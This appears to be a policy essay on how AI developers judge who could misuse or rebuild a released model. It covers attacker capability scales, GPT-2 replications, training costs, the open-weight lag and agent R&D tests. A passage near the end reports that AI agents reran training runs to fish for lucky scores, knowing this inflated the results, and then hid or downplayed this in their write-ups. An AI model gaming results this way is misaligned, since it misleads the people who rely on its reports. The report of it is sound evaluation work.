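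RAND developed the scale in consultation with experts and interviewed 32 people for the study, including government security staff, industry specialists and employees of leading AI companies. Experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of 38 attack methods would be at each level. The published scores are what RAND called a conceptual "center of mass" rather than true averages, because most experts commented on only a minority of the methods and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. Eight methods were scored as infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5.

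An older scale comes from Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US Department of Energy. Power companies and other operators of critical infrastructure could not read classified intelligence about their attackers. *Categorizing Threat* (Duggan, Thomas and colleagues, 2007) therefore introduced a matrix that intelligence agencies could use to describe a group without naming it. The matrix has eight levels, and Level 1 is the most dangerous.

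Each level is defined by a group's commitment and resources. Commitment covers intensity (whether the group accepts imprisonment or deaths in pursuit of its goal), stealth, and the time it can devote to preparation. Resources cover the number of technical staff, knowledge of computers and of physical attack, and the ability to get someone inside a restricted system. A Level 1 group has hundreds of technical staff, can prepare for decades and scores high on everything else, while a Level 8 group has one or a few people, can prepare for days or weeks, and scores low on the rest.

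Duggan and colleagues deliberately left money out of the attributes. They argued that currency changes in value and is hard to convert into ability, and that buying outside help can make a group easier to detect. They treated funding as a multiplier that may strengthen other attributes without changing the group's level.

The matrix gives odd results when only one kind of skill matters. Level 2 groups have moderate knowledge of computers and high knowledge of physical attack, while Level 3 groups have the reverse, so the supposedly weaker Level 3 groups are more worrying for misuse of a language model. Duggan and colleagues also assumed that more technical staff always means more knowledge, but in their matrix Level 7 groups have tens of staff and little knowledge, while Level 6 groups have a handful of staff and moderate knowledge. They also assumed that one person or a few people cannot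 have expert knowledge, which fits machine learning badly, since two Brown University students rebuilt GPT-2 in 2019.

The standards body OASIS Open (2025) publishes STIX, a standard format that organisations use to exchange information about attackers. STIX avoids some of these difficulties by recording less in each rank. In version 2.0, the section *Threat Actor Sophistication* lists seven levels of skill: none, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator and strategic. A "strategic" actor can influence supply chains so that products reach buyers with weaknesses in them. An earlier version, *ThreatActorSophisticationVocab-1.0*, stopped at "innovator", an actor who discovers unknown software flaws and develops new methods of attack.

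STIX 2.0 records an attacker's resources separately from skill, so it can describe a brilliant attacker with almost no money or a minimally skilled one with the resources of an organised crime ring. This matters for AI because a skilled student with no money needs different published items from a fraud ring that has money but no programmers.

| Attribute | Solaiman and colleagues | RAND | Duggan and colleagues | *Threat Actor Sophistication* |
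|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of levels | 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Skill | In general terms | Yes | Computer and physical skills separately | Yes, in detail |
| Staff | No | 1 to 1,000 | "Ones" to "hundreds" | No |
| Time | Only a "long-term agenda" at the top | Days to years | Days to decades | No |
| Money | "Resources" in general | $1,000 to $1 billion | Only as a multiplier | In a separate field |
| Access to the target | No | Yes | Yes | No |
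| Determination | Partly | Through the priority of the operation | Yes, as "intensity" | No |
| Experience of training models, data, compute | No | No | No | No |

The last row is a problem for anyone deciding whether to publish a paper, because these scales are mostly about breaking into computers, and a gang of expert hackers may never have trained a neural network.

### An actor written into a threshold

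Several AI companies publish frameworks that match a model's capabilities to the safeguards it requires. Such a framework needs to specify an actor, because a model increases some people's abilities more than others'. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which differ mainly in whom the model would help.

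A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain and then use known kinds of weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons. A model reaches it if a "well-resourced team" could use the model to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote gives, as an example of such a team, a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top universities.

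A model that explains a known method well enough for a chemistry graduate to follow, but has no new ideas, could reach the lower threshold while adding almost nothing to the well-resourced team, which has people who know the method. Another model could reach the higher threshold but be useless to the graduate, if it supplied the design insight of a top specialist in a form only doctoral researchers can use.

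The word "otherwise" also needs a definition. Anthropic gives the example of a comparison with a world that has access only to the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date stops the baseline from rising each time a rival releases a stronger model. But the threshold then measures progress since 2023, which may be much more than any one release adds.

The choice of actor also determines the safeguards. At the lower threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the weights will make individuals and relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. It mentions precautions against opportunistic theft. At the higher threshold, the defences should also hold against well-staffed attackers, which Anthropic expects to require security roughly at RAND's Level 4, designed to thwart most OC4 operations. These are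 recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them if its competitors don't.

Anthropic has changed how it defines the actors it considers. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs", but the 2026 text describes a team by its money and its staff's training, without requiring a state. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that its security standard at the time had to stop. It gave as much weight to the number of people in a category as to their ability, reasoning that the danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one barely affected the total.

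### Companies and states

A rival laboratory deciding whether to rebuild a model needs different things from a burglar, and its capability is usually measured by the inputs to training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name compute, data and algorithms (the techniques that make training efficient). Skilled staff might count as a fourth input, since researchers have not written down much of what they know about algorithms.

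RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with Shevlane's estimate of $25,000 to $50,000 for GPT-2. GPT-4's training data is rumoured to have exceeded 10 terabytes, 250 times GPT-2's 40 gigabytes. Training the model took an estimated several thousand GPU-years. A GPU-year is the work one AI chip does in a year, so analysts can rank laboratories by the number of chips they own. If a model takes 5,000 GPU-years, a company with 20,000 suitable chips could train it in three months, while a university with 500 would need ten years.

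A ranking by chips or money goes out of date quickly. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" (Ho et al., 2024) reports that, across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, and with compute prices unchanged, a model that cost $78 million to train would cost about $10 million two years later and $1.2 million after four, which many more actors could afford. But only laboratories that know the better methods get this saving, so two companies with identical chips may be years apart in what they can train.

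The models a laboratory has recently trained are more direct evidence, since they show that its chips, data and staff work together. But a laboratory may keep its best model private, so its published models show only the least it can do. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI was unsure whether and how quickly other laboratories would develop something similar, and that it could later learn little about how replication efforts were going.

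Figures for states are even rougher and mostly concern hacking. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, with $2.6 billion more for training. It also cites a remark by the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and allegations that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year. These figures come from such different kinds of sources that they can't be put in a single ranking with much confidence.

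North Korea might be able to mount an OC5 operation even though its alleged annual spending is less than the $1 billion limit for one. RAND warns against ruling out a state on such grounds, because a state that has already built its tools and networks can reuse them, so its next operation costs far less than developing the ability from scratch. OC5 operations also take years, so their cost can be spread over several annual budgets.

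Hackers who steal a model's weights avoid having to train it, just as they would if the weights were published. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model like GPT-4 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process, or under $7 for a million words. A state with excellent hackers and no AI industry could therefore rank near the bottom at developing models but near the top at using other people's.

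### Where the ranks mislead

Levels rank actors but don't measure how far apart they are. On RAND's scale, the budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. An "average threat level of 3" would therefore be meaningless, as would a claim that a model moves actors up by half a level. Applying the theory of who gains from a publication requires each actor's chance of success with and without it. RAND's feasibility scores come closest to this, but they describe stealing weights from an average technology company with basic security, and a score of 4 doesn't mean that success is twice as likely as with a score of 2.

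Most of the scales also mix skill with motive. OpenAI's middle tier is "able and willing", so a capable programmer with no interest in spam doesn't fit it. Duggan and colleagues deliberately left out a group's goals but included how intensely it pursues them. RAND asked its experts to consider both whether an attacker could use a method and whether it would be willing to, given the cost and risk. A low score may therefore mean that a group is unable to do something or that it is unwilling to. The difference matters for a release, because a model that makes an attack cheap may lead a group that always had the skill to carry it out.

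Low-ranking actors can succeed when the target is weak. Duggan and colleagues conceded that a Level 8 group may reach the same objective as a Level 1 group through an unprotected weakness or luck. A Harvard Belfer Center essay on what "sophistication" means in cyber operations offers a more careful definition, partly to identify targets so vulnerable that attackers need no sophistication. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even OC1 attackers could exploit leaked passwords and misconfigured systems.

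A more serious difficulty for judging AI releases is that a better tool can move a person from one tier to another. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, a set of hacking puzzles that most participants, including technical users, had failed to solve in an earlier RAND trial with 2025 chatbots. Using models available in April 2026, the agent solved each puzzle in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The result shows that low-skilled people could do more in 2026 than a year earlier, though not that a novice could break into a well-guarded company, because the puzzles had no defenders trying to stop the intruder.

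Solaiman and colleagues had expected a similar change on a smaller scale. They compared a future service for mass-producing text with an app for making deepfakes and with LOIC, a simple program for flooding websites with traffic, both of which gave unskilled people abilities they lacked. They thought better tools would narrow the gap between tiers without closing it. The change is hard to capture in Sandia's matrix because Duggan and colleagues counted only knowledge inside the group and excluded whatever it found or bought elsewhere. Yet their example of a high-level threat was the 2007 attack on Estonia's government, banking and newspaper websites. Many of those attacks came from ordinary computers, partly because someone had posted instructions on Russian-language sites.

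Analysts place actors at the top of every scale largely by assumption. RAND's experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two highest levels, and many of those with national security experience said that the vast majority of attacks at those two levels never become public. RAND concluded that evidence from detected operations alone would understate what the strongest states can do. This is a sound reason for caution when designing defences, but it gives less support to OpenAI's inference that withholding a model makes little difference to states. That inference was reasonably safe for GPT-2, which students could rebuild. It is weaker for a model that costs $200 million to train, because an intelligence service's skill at hacking does not show that it could produce one.

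### Why coarse ranks can be enough

People mostly use these scales to choose safeguards, and a rough rank is often enough for that. RAND put criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees together in OC3, although they have little in common, because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, so a finer division would not change the security budget much. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, uses the same logic in its Cyber Prep method, in which an organisation sets its level of preparedness by the level of adversary it expects.

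Choosing a level requires little precision under RAND's procedure. Each method of attack has a feasibility score at each level, and a countermeasure belongs in the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1, so a score of 3 leads to the same choice as a score of 4. Because each level includes the abilities of those below it, a company that prepares for a criminal syndicate has also prepared for a hobbyist. An error of one level can still be expensive near the top. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that protecting research ideas at the two highest levels could mean isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel, while the two lowest require little beyond good industry practice.

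The defence is weaker when the decision is whether to publish. In security, assuming the strongest plausible attacker is cautious because measures that stop that attacker will usually stop everyone else. But a publication may help the strongest attacker least, so an assessment based on that assumption can miss the actors who would benefit most. Anthropic's lower threshold handles this better because it specifies a weaker actor, the graduate, and requires a separate judgment about that person.

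Even then, someone has to find out what a graduate or a small team can do with the published material. For GPT-2, the first hard evidence came from people who tried to rebuild it.

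## Replication records: what it took to rebuild GPT-2 and later models

Between 2019 and 2021 Shevlane interviewed several people who had rebuilt GPT-2 or something close to it. They described the hours they spent, the hardware they used and the mistakes they made, details that a label such as "moderate programming skills" leaves out.

### An undergraduate's attempt

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, spent about 200 hours on his version of GPT-2. He told Shevlane that he had almost no experience with TensorFlow, the Google software library OpenAI had used. He had never worked with transformers, GPT-2's type of neural network, or with TPUs, Google's chips for training such networks. OpenAI's published code contained the model's structure, which he called "basically 80% of what you need". He wrote the programs that fed in text and ran the training. He also spent €600 to €800 of his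 own money on cloud services for gathering data and running tests.

In June 2019 Leahy announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and would publish it the following month unless somebody changed his mind. Rowan Zellers, a researcher at the University of Washington, argued that this reflected badly on staged release, since even an undergraduate could reproduce the model. But the copy was weaker than the smallest GPT-2, although it had 12 times as many parameters, so judging by size alone would wrongly date the replication of GPT-2 to June. Zellers thought Leahy had got nearly everything right but had trained the model on too little text and probably missed some training settings. He said Leahy could have got much better results with another month and more money.

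Leahy believed that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done the same, and that the main obstacle was compute. His experience supports the weaker claim that a beginner could get a training program running in about five weeks of full-time work, but needed more skill to notice that the result was poor and correct it.

Leahy also decided not to publish his model, for reasons unrelated to his ability. Jack Clark, who ran OpenAI's policy team, told him how propagandists might use such a model, but Leahy was still inclined to release it. Then Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of future AI systems, argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm but that laboratories needed to be able to take their time over a release. Leahy changed his mind at once, because he did not want to be known as the first person to break that norm.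 OpenAI's caution had also helped attract him to the project because, he said, it was "much cooler to do something scary".

### Ten runs at Brown University

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, published their copy of GPT-2 on 22 August 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, and on most text-prediction tests it scored slightly worse than OpenAI's largest model but better than the second largest. It was the first model of roughly that quality that anyone could easily download. The students had emailed some of the GPT-2 researchers for technical advice and received no reply.

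The students trained ten models, changing the dataset or another part of the method each time, using about $500,000 worth of compute that Google had given them. The first model was the best. Their announcement, "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too", originally gave the $500,000 figure, and a reader asked whether the title applied only to people with a spare $500,000. The students removed the figure because they thought it was misleading. Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of the compute had been wasted, and that someone willing to wait more than a month for a single training run could replicate GPT-2 for under $10,000.

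His estimate assumes that the first attempt works. The students turned out not to need their nine later models, but they could not have known that their first would remain the best. Leahy's single main attempt failed. Someone budgeting for a replication in 2019 would have needed either money for several runs or enough experience to get it right in one, so $10,000 is closer to what an expert would have paid than to what a novice would have.

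### Grover, CTRL and free compute from Google

Zellers's own team, from the University of Washington and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, had published a comparable model, Grover, before either student project was finished. The team began work in April 2019 and released its paper in late May. It trained Grover on news articles along with details such as their headlines and web addresses, so a user could steer the model by supplying a headline. Grover needed fewer attempts than GPT-2 to produce a realistic article. The team published the smaller models and, unlike OpenAI, its training code, but at first it sent the largest model only to researchers who asked for it by email.

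The Grover team held back its models that were the same sizes as the GPT-2 models OpenAI was withholding. Shevlane doubted that size was the right basis for this decision, because Grover was better at generating fake news than a GPT-2 of the same size. In September 2019 the team released its largest model to everyone, arguing that similar models were already public.

That month Salesforce, a business software company, also published CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. Users could ask CTRL for text in a particular style, such as that of Reddit's conspiracy theory forum. Salesforce's researchers argued that publishing the model would help others reproduce the work and counter misuse. They asked users not to promote violence or hate with it, but acknowledged that the request had no legal force. They had consulted the Partnership on AI about the release, but not OpenAI's policy team.

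All of these projects trained their models on Google's cloud service, and Google gave most of them free or subsidised compute. Staff of a Google programme had granted Leahy access without knowing what he was building. The chips had too little memory for a model of 1.5 billion parameters, and he had nearly given up when the staff asked him for feedback. When he mentioned GPT-2, they offered him a full cluster of newer chips. The Brown students' application through the programme's website was unsuccessful, but someone at their university knew the head of the team. Google was happy to help but asked them to publish quietly, because Leahy's announcement had drawn too much attention.

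Gokaslan thought Google wanted researchers to publish work on large models that, for a time, were much easier to train on Google's TPUs than on any other chip. Training them on graphics chips (GPUs) from its competitor Nvidia took a lot of extra code. In August 2019 Nvidia published code that solved the problem, along with a paper on its own 8.3-billion-parameter model, whose weights it withheld. Gokaslan said a high school student with that code and enough money could now train such a model.

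Hardware sellers therefore had a commercial reason to remove the main obstacle to replicating GPT-2. It is hard to infer much about attackers from the 2019 cases, because none of the replicators was trying to deceive anyone and most relied on a company's goodwill. A spammer could perhaps have joined the programme as Leahy did, without describing a project, but would have had to explain himself to get the larger cluster. The Brown students relied on an acquaintance. A criminal without access to the programme or a similar acquaintance would have had to pay the market price for computing power.

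### How long the delay lasted

Shevlane called staged release a partial success and estimated that about four to seven months passed before a malicious actor could have downloaded a model similar to the full GPT-2. The release dates are consistent with this range.

| Date (2019) | Months after the announcement | What happened | Could a stranger get a model like the full GPT-2? |
|---|---|---|---|
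| Late May | 3½ | Grover team publishes its code and smaller models | Only by posing as a researcher |
| June | 4 | Leahy announces his copy, then withholds it | No, and the copy was weak |
| August | 6 | Brown students publish their copy | Yes |
| September | 7 | Salesforce publishes CTRL; the largest Grover becomes public | Yes |
| November | 9 | OpenAI publishes the full GPT-2 | Yes |

A determined impostor could have obtained the largest Grover after about four months, and by seven months there were several models to choose from. Someone who only wanted to download a file had to wait six months. A group with money and some expertise could have had a model sooner by training its own from Grover's code in the summer. An unskilled prankster, who needed a ready-made tool, probably waited longer.

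The delay also depended on companies that could have ended it but chose not to. Hugging Face trained its own GPT-2 and promised not to release a larger version until OpenAI did. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, did the same out of respect for its colleagues, although it thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of fake news. In June researchers at Facebook and Harvard described a model with 1.4 billion parameters but did not release its weights. Shevlane argues that companies could hold to this policy because they review papers before publication and employ lawyers and public relations staff. Universities have little power to stop a researcher from publishing, and academics wrote more than half of the papers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The papers accepted there in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations.

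These cases are known because somebody published a paper, announced a model or spoke to an interviewer. A spy agency or fraud ring that trained a copy would have had no reason to tell anyone. The public record therefore gives an upper limit on the delay for capable actors, and roughly the actual delay for everyone who depended on others to publish.

### What counts as the cost

Published figures for the cost of a GPT-2 range from $500,000 to about $40. Some of the difference comes from seven years of progress, but even the figures for 2019 vary fiftyfold.

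| Model | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | Rental price of one successful run, worked out later | $43,000 |
| Leahy's copy, 2019 | Market value of donated compute, for a weaker model | $43,000 |
| Brown students' copy, 2019 | Market value of donated compute, for ten runs | $500,000 |
| Gokaslan's estimate, 2019 | One run, with more than a month's wait | Under $10,000 |
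| llm.c, 2024 | One 24-hour run on rented chips | $672 |
| nanochat, October 2025 | One 12-hour run | About $290 |
| nanochat, January 2026 | One three-hour run | $73 |
| nanochat, by March 2026 | One run of 1.65 hours | About $40 |

Both $43,000 figures are approximate. The one for OpenAI comes from Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder. His write-up, *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), multiplies 32 TPUs by 168 hours by $8 an hour, and cites a Reddit thread and a Hugging Face page. It covers only the final training run, not any earlier attempts. Leahy's figure is his own valuation of the hardware Google gave him. Neither figure includes wages. At $50 an hour, Leahy's 200 hours of work would have added $10,000, as much as Gokaslan's estimate.

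A laboratory deciding whether to publish a model needs a separate estimate of the cost of rebuilding it for each kind of actor. A student whose sponsor pays for the hardware spends a few hundred euros and works through a vacation. A company in a hurry, which must also pay for failed attempts, could spend several hundred thousand dollars. A patient expert might rebuild the model for $10,000.

### GPT-3, and the falling price of GPT-2

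Students could not repeat this with GPT-3, the next model, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and let outsiders use the model only through its own servers. Ben Cottier examined how similar models spread in *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022). The first explicit replication whose weights outsiders could obtain was Meta's OPT-175B, which appeared 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, and Meta gave the full-sized version's weights only to researchers who applied. Cottier concluded that lack of compute had held other developers back the most, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the necessary machine learning and engineering skills. Sponsors mattered again for BLOOM, a model of similar size that an international group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer and that anyone could download from July 2022.

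GPT-2 became cheaper to rebuild. In 2024 Karpathy used llm.c, his compact training program, to reproduce the full-sized model in 24 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. In October 2025 he published nanochat, which contains everything needed to train a small chatbot. Willison reported in *nanochat* that a 12-hour run at about $24 an hour gave a model slightly better than GPT-2. By the end of January 2026 a run took 3.04 hours and cost about $73, and Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's calculation that the price had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. A week later the nanochat leaderboard listed a run of 2.76 hours. By March the record was 1.65 hours, according to the software company Apidog. A run of that length would cost about $40 at the same hourly price.

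These runs match GPT-2's ability but not its size. Karpathy measures ability with CORE, a score that combines 22 tests. GPT-2 scores 0.2565, and one of the early nanochat models that beat that score has about 561 million parameters, roughly a third as many as GPT-2. Newer chips account for part of the saving, and better training methods for much of the rest. The figures leave out the months Karpathy spent tuning the program by hand, but he published the result, so others don't have to repeat that work. They can also avoid repeating the failed experiments at Brown, provided that the students described them.

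One person can now build a model well beyond GPT-2. Vergnes (2026), in *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, describes a model of 3.8 billion parameters that he built in the evenings. The final training took 43 hours on eight rented chips. The $998 comes to about $23 an hour, so it appears to cover only the rent for that training, not his labour or the graphics card he used for debugging. The model scored 0.384 on the CORE benchmark, compared with 0.310 for an earlier $1,000 version of nanochat.

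*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why cheaper replication may not let everybody catch up. When training becomes more efficient, more actors can afford a model of a given quality (the access effect), but every actor can also train a better model with its existing budget (the performance effect). A spammer who could not afford to train GPT-2 in 2019 can train its equal in 2026 for the price of a meal, while a company with a billion dollars can use the same improvements to build something far stronger. The largest investors therefore tend to reach a new ability first. If that ability is dangerous, defenders have until others reach it to prepare.

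### The gap between closed and open-weight models

Researchers now estimate that time by comparing closed models, which developers offer only through their own services, with open-weight models. On an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag has widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at about three months.

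*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a simpler method with a different index. It counts the days since a public closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Several other major releases since 2024 were between two and six months behind on the day they appeared.

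The lag is longer for some abilities. On hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured an older version, GLM-5.2. It found a lag of about four months on short hacking tasks and about seven on simulated attacks against a company's network, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute put less weight on the network result because it had fewer scenarios to test. It also thought it might have slightly underestimated the open models, since it had not tuned them for the tests.

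Having a model's weights also doesn't mean being able to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla report that estimated the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The weights of Kimi K3, one of the models behind this general picture, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised chips. On the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A company can rent the hardware or pay someone else to run the model. A person who wants to run a model at home has to wait longer for similar performance, although in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the leading models from a year earlier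 or less.

The four-month lag is close to the four to seven months that staged release gained in 2019, but the two figures measure different things. The Brown students worked from OpenAI's paper and code. The developers of today's open-weight models are well-funded companies that mostly develop their own methods in parallel, and the developers of closed models publish far less about how they work. Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, none of which came with enough information about the training data for others to rebuild it. The lag therefore shows how long an actor that cannot train a model must wait for someone else to release one openly, but it is weak evidence of how many actors could have trained it. The lag also starts at a closed model's release, when a laboratory may already have had the ability in private for months.

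### Whether AI agents can supply the missing skill

Leahy lacked experience and compute. An AI agent that could read a paper, write the code and correct its own mistakes would supply the experience, so someone in his position would only need to pay for the compute.

*PaperBench* (Starace and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, tested whether AI agents could rebuild the results of 20 papers from ICML 2024 without using the authors' code. The original authors helped to write the marking schemes, which split the work into 8,316 graded tasks. The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0% on average. On a subset of three papers, people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%. An agent in early 2025 could therefore do part of a replication, but an inexperienced user would have had to do the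 rest.

In later tests, agents try to improve on the best human work as well as repeat it. Many use the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2-like model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and spring 2026, volunteers cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two on the same hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, compared the agents' work with the volunteers'. Using interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by an AI model, METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. Most of those hours went on ideas that failed, and the contest's published times do not include that work.

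METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The person who runs the contest thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, though many were unoriginal.

Newer models did far better in a test by Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and so gains from such research. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs in which 18 models worked without human help on one part of the training method. GPT-5.5 closed 8.1% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, and Claude Fable 5 closed 81.7% over 8.7 days. The open-weight Kimi K3 closed 52.2%, which matters for misuse because nobody can withdraw it or monitor its use. According to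 The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*, an agent working for one night also found improvements to Karpathy's own GPT-2 program that he had missed in months of tuning it by hand.

In all of these contests an agent can try something, get a score and try again. Agents do worse when they must decide for themselves what to try and whether it worked. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) presents two case studies in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the unpublished paper's authors rejected both pieces of work.

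*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a larger test by Epoch AI that separates having an idea from carrying it out. The researchers chose a recent method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access, and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers adjusted for its method's much slower training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods Sol knew. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement.

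The researchers then tested models that did know about SDPO. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without mentioning it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that agents still have trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out.

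In the terms of the earlier theory, the test with the paper hidden estimates an agent's chance of having the knowledge anyway, and the test with the paper supplied estimates its chance of using the publication. Publication helped, but one method and a handful of runs are too little evidence to quantify either chance. Matching the paper's best score is also a stricter standard than most attackers need to meet. A partial copy like Astra's might be good enough for a fraud ring, as the Brown students' slightly inferior GPT-2 would have been in 2019. The newest models in the test were already a few months old by December 2026.

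The agents' reports were a separate problem. Sol and Fable 5 both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their own notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Epoch's researchers discovered this by checking every result. A skilled user could do the same, but a novice who relied on an agent to rebuild a model might wrongly believe that it had worked, as Leahy did in June 2019, and would be less likely to notice the mistake.

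## Tests on models: how much each release adds

A replication shows only what it takes to rebuild a model. Releasing a family of models in steps makes it easier to measure what people gain from having one. A tester gives the new version and the previous one the same task and compares the results. If the new version does hardly any better, publishing it adds little for people who already have the previous one. Testers can compare a new model with rival developers' models in the same way. OpenAI compared successive versions of GPT-2, and government institutes now compare open-weight models with their predecessors and rivals.

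### Fake news from three sizes of GPT-2

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether people believed GPT-2's fake news. They gave the model the first sentence or two of a New York Times article about the US seizure of a North Korean cargo ship and let it write the rest. In the summer of 2019 they recruited about 500 people for each model size through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read either the original article or a machine-written version and judged how credible it was.

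According to Solaiman and colleagues, readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two larger versions was about 75%, statistically similar to the figure for the real article. One story from the 774-million-parameter version scored higher than the real article.

The researchers had picked these stories by hand. According to the appendix to their published article, *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, they discarded drafts with mistakes of grammar or fact and drafts that wandered off the subject, such as one that went from "Kimi Jong Un" to instructions for a green Easter cake. Solaiman and colleagues report in one footnote that the researchers kept the most readable three or four of every 20 drafts, and in another that they kept two or three of every 25.

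The medium-sized model seems to have left the researchers few good stories to choose from. Two of the three stories readers saw from it contain mistakes that the appendix gives as examples of what the researchers screened out. In one, a US congressman chairs a committee that does not exist. The other gives "DPRK" as the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. The medium model also had more help, because all its stories continued from two human-written sentences, while some from the larger models continued from only one. The gain from a larger model was therefore probably bigger than the difference between 66% and 75%.

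In October, Kreps and McCain reported a follow-up study with no hand-picked stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each version, and a program stripped out advertisements and other stray text. For each version, 200 people read a story and rated it from 1 to 4 for how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers combined the ratings into an index from 1 to 10.

| GPT-2 version | Hand-picked stories that readers found credible | Average score, automated stories | Gain over the previous size |
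|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million | About 66% | 6.07 | |
| 774 million | About 75% | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | About 75% | 6.91 | 0.19 |

Each step roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the last added less than a third as much credibility as the one before, and this increase was not statistically significant. OpenAI cited the small increase in November. It had already published the 774-million-parameter version in August, so the follow-up came too late to inform that release, which added more credibility.

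Averages can hide an improvement in a model's best work. For the full model, 19 of the 200 readers gave top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version. Kreps and McCain took this as a sign that the full model's best stories were better, but a difference of five readers could easily be due to chance.

The readers' comments help explain why the scores were so close. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. They cared more about believability than accuracy, and believability varied less with model size. Some suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written the story.

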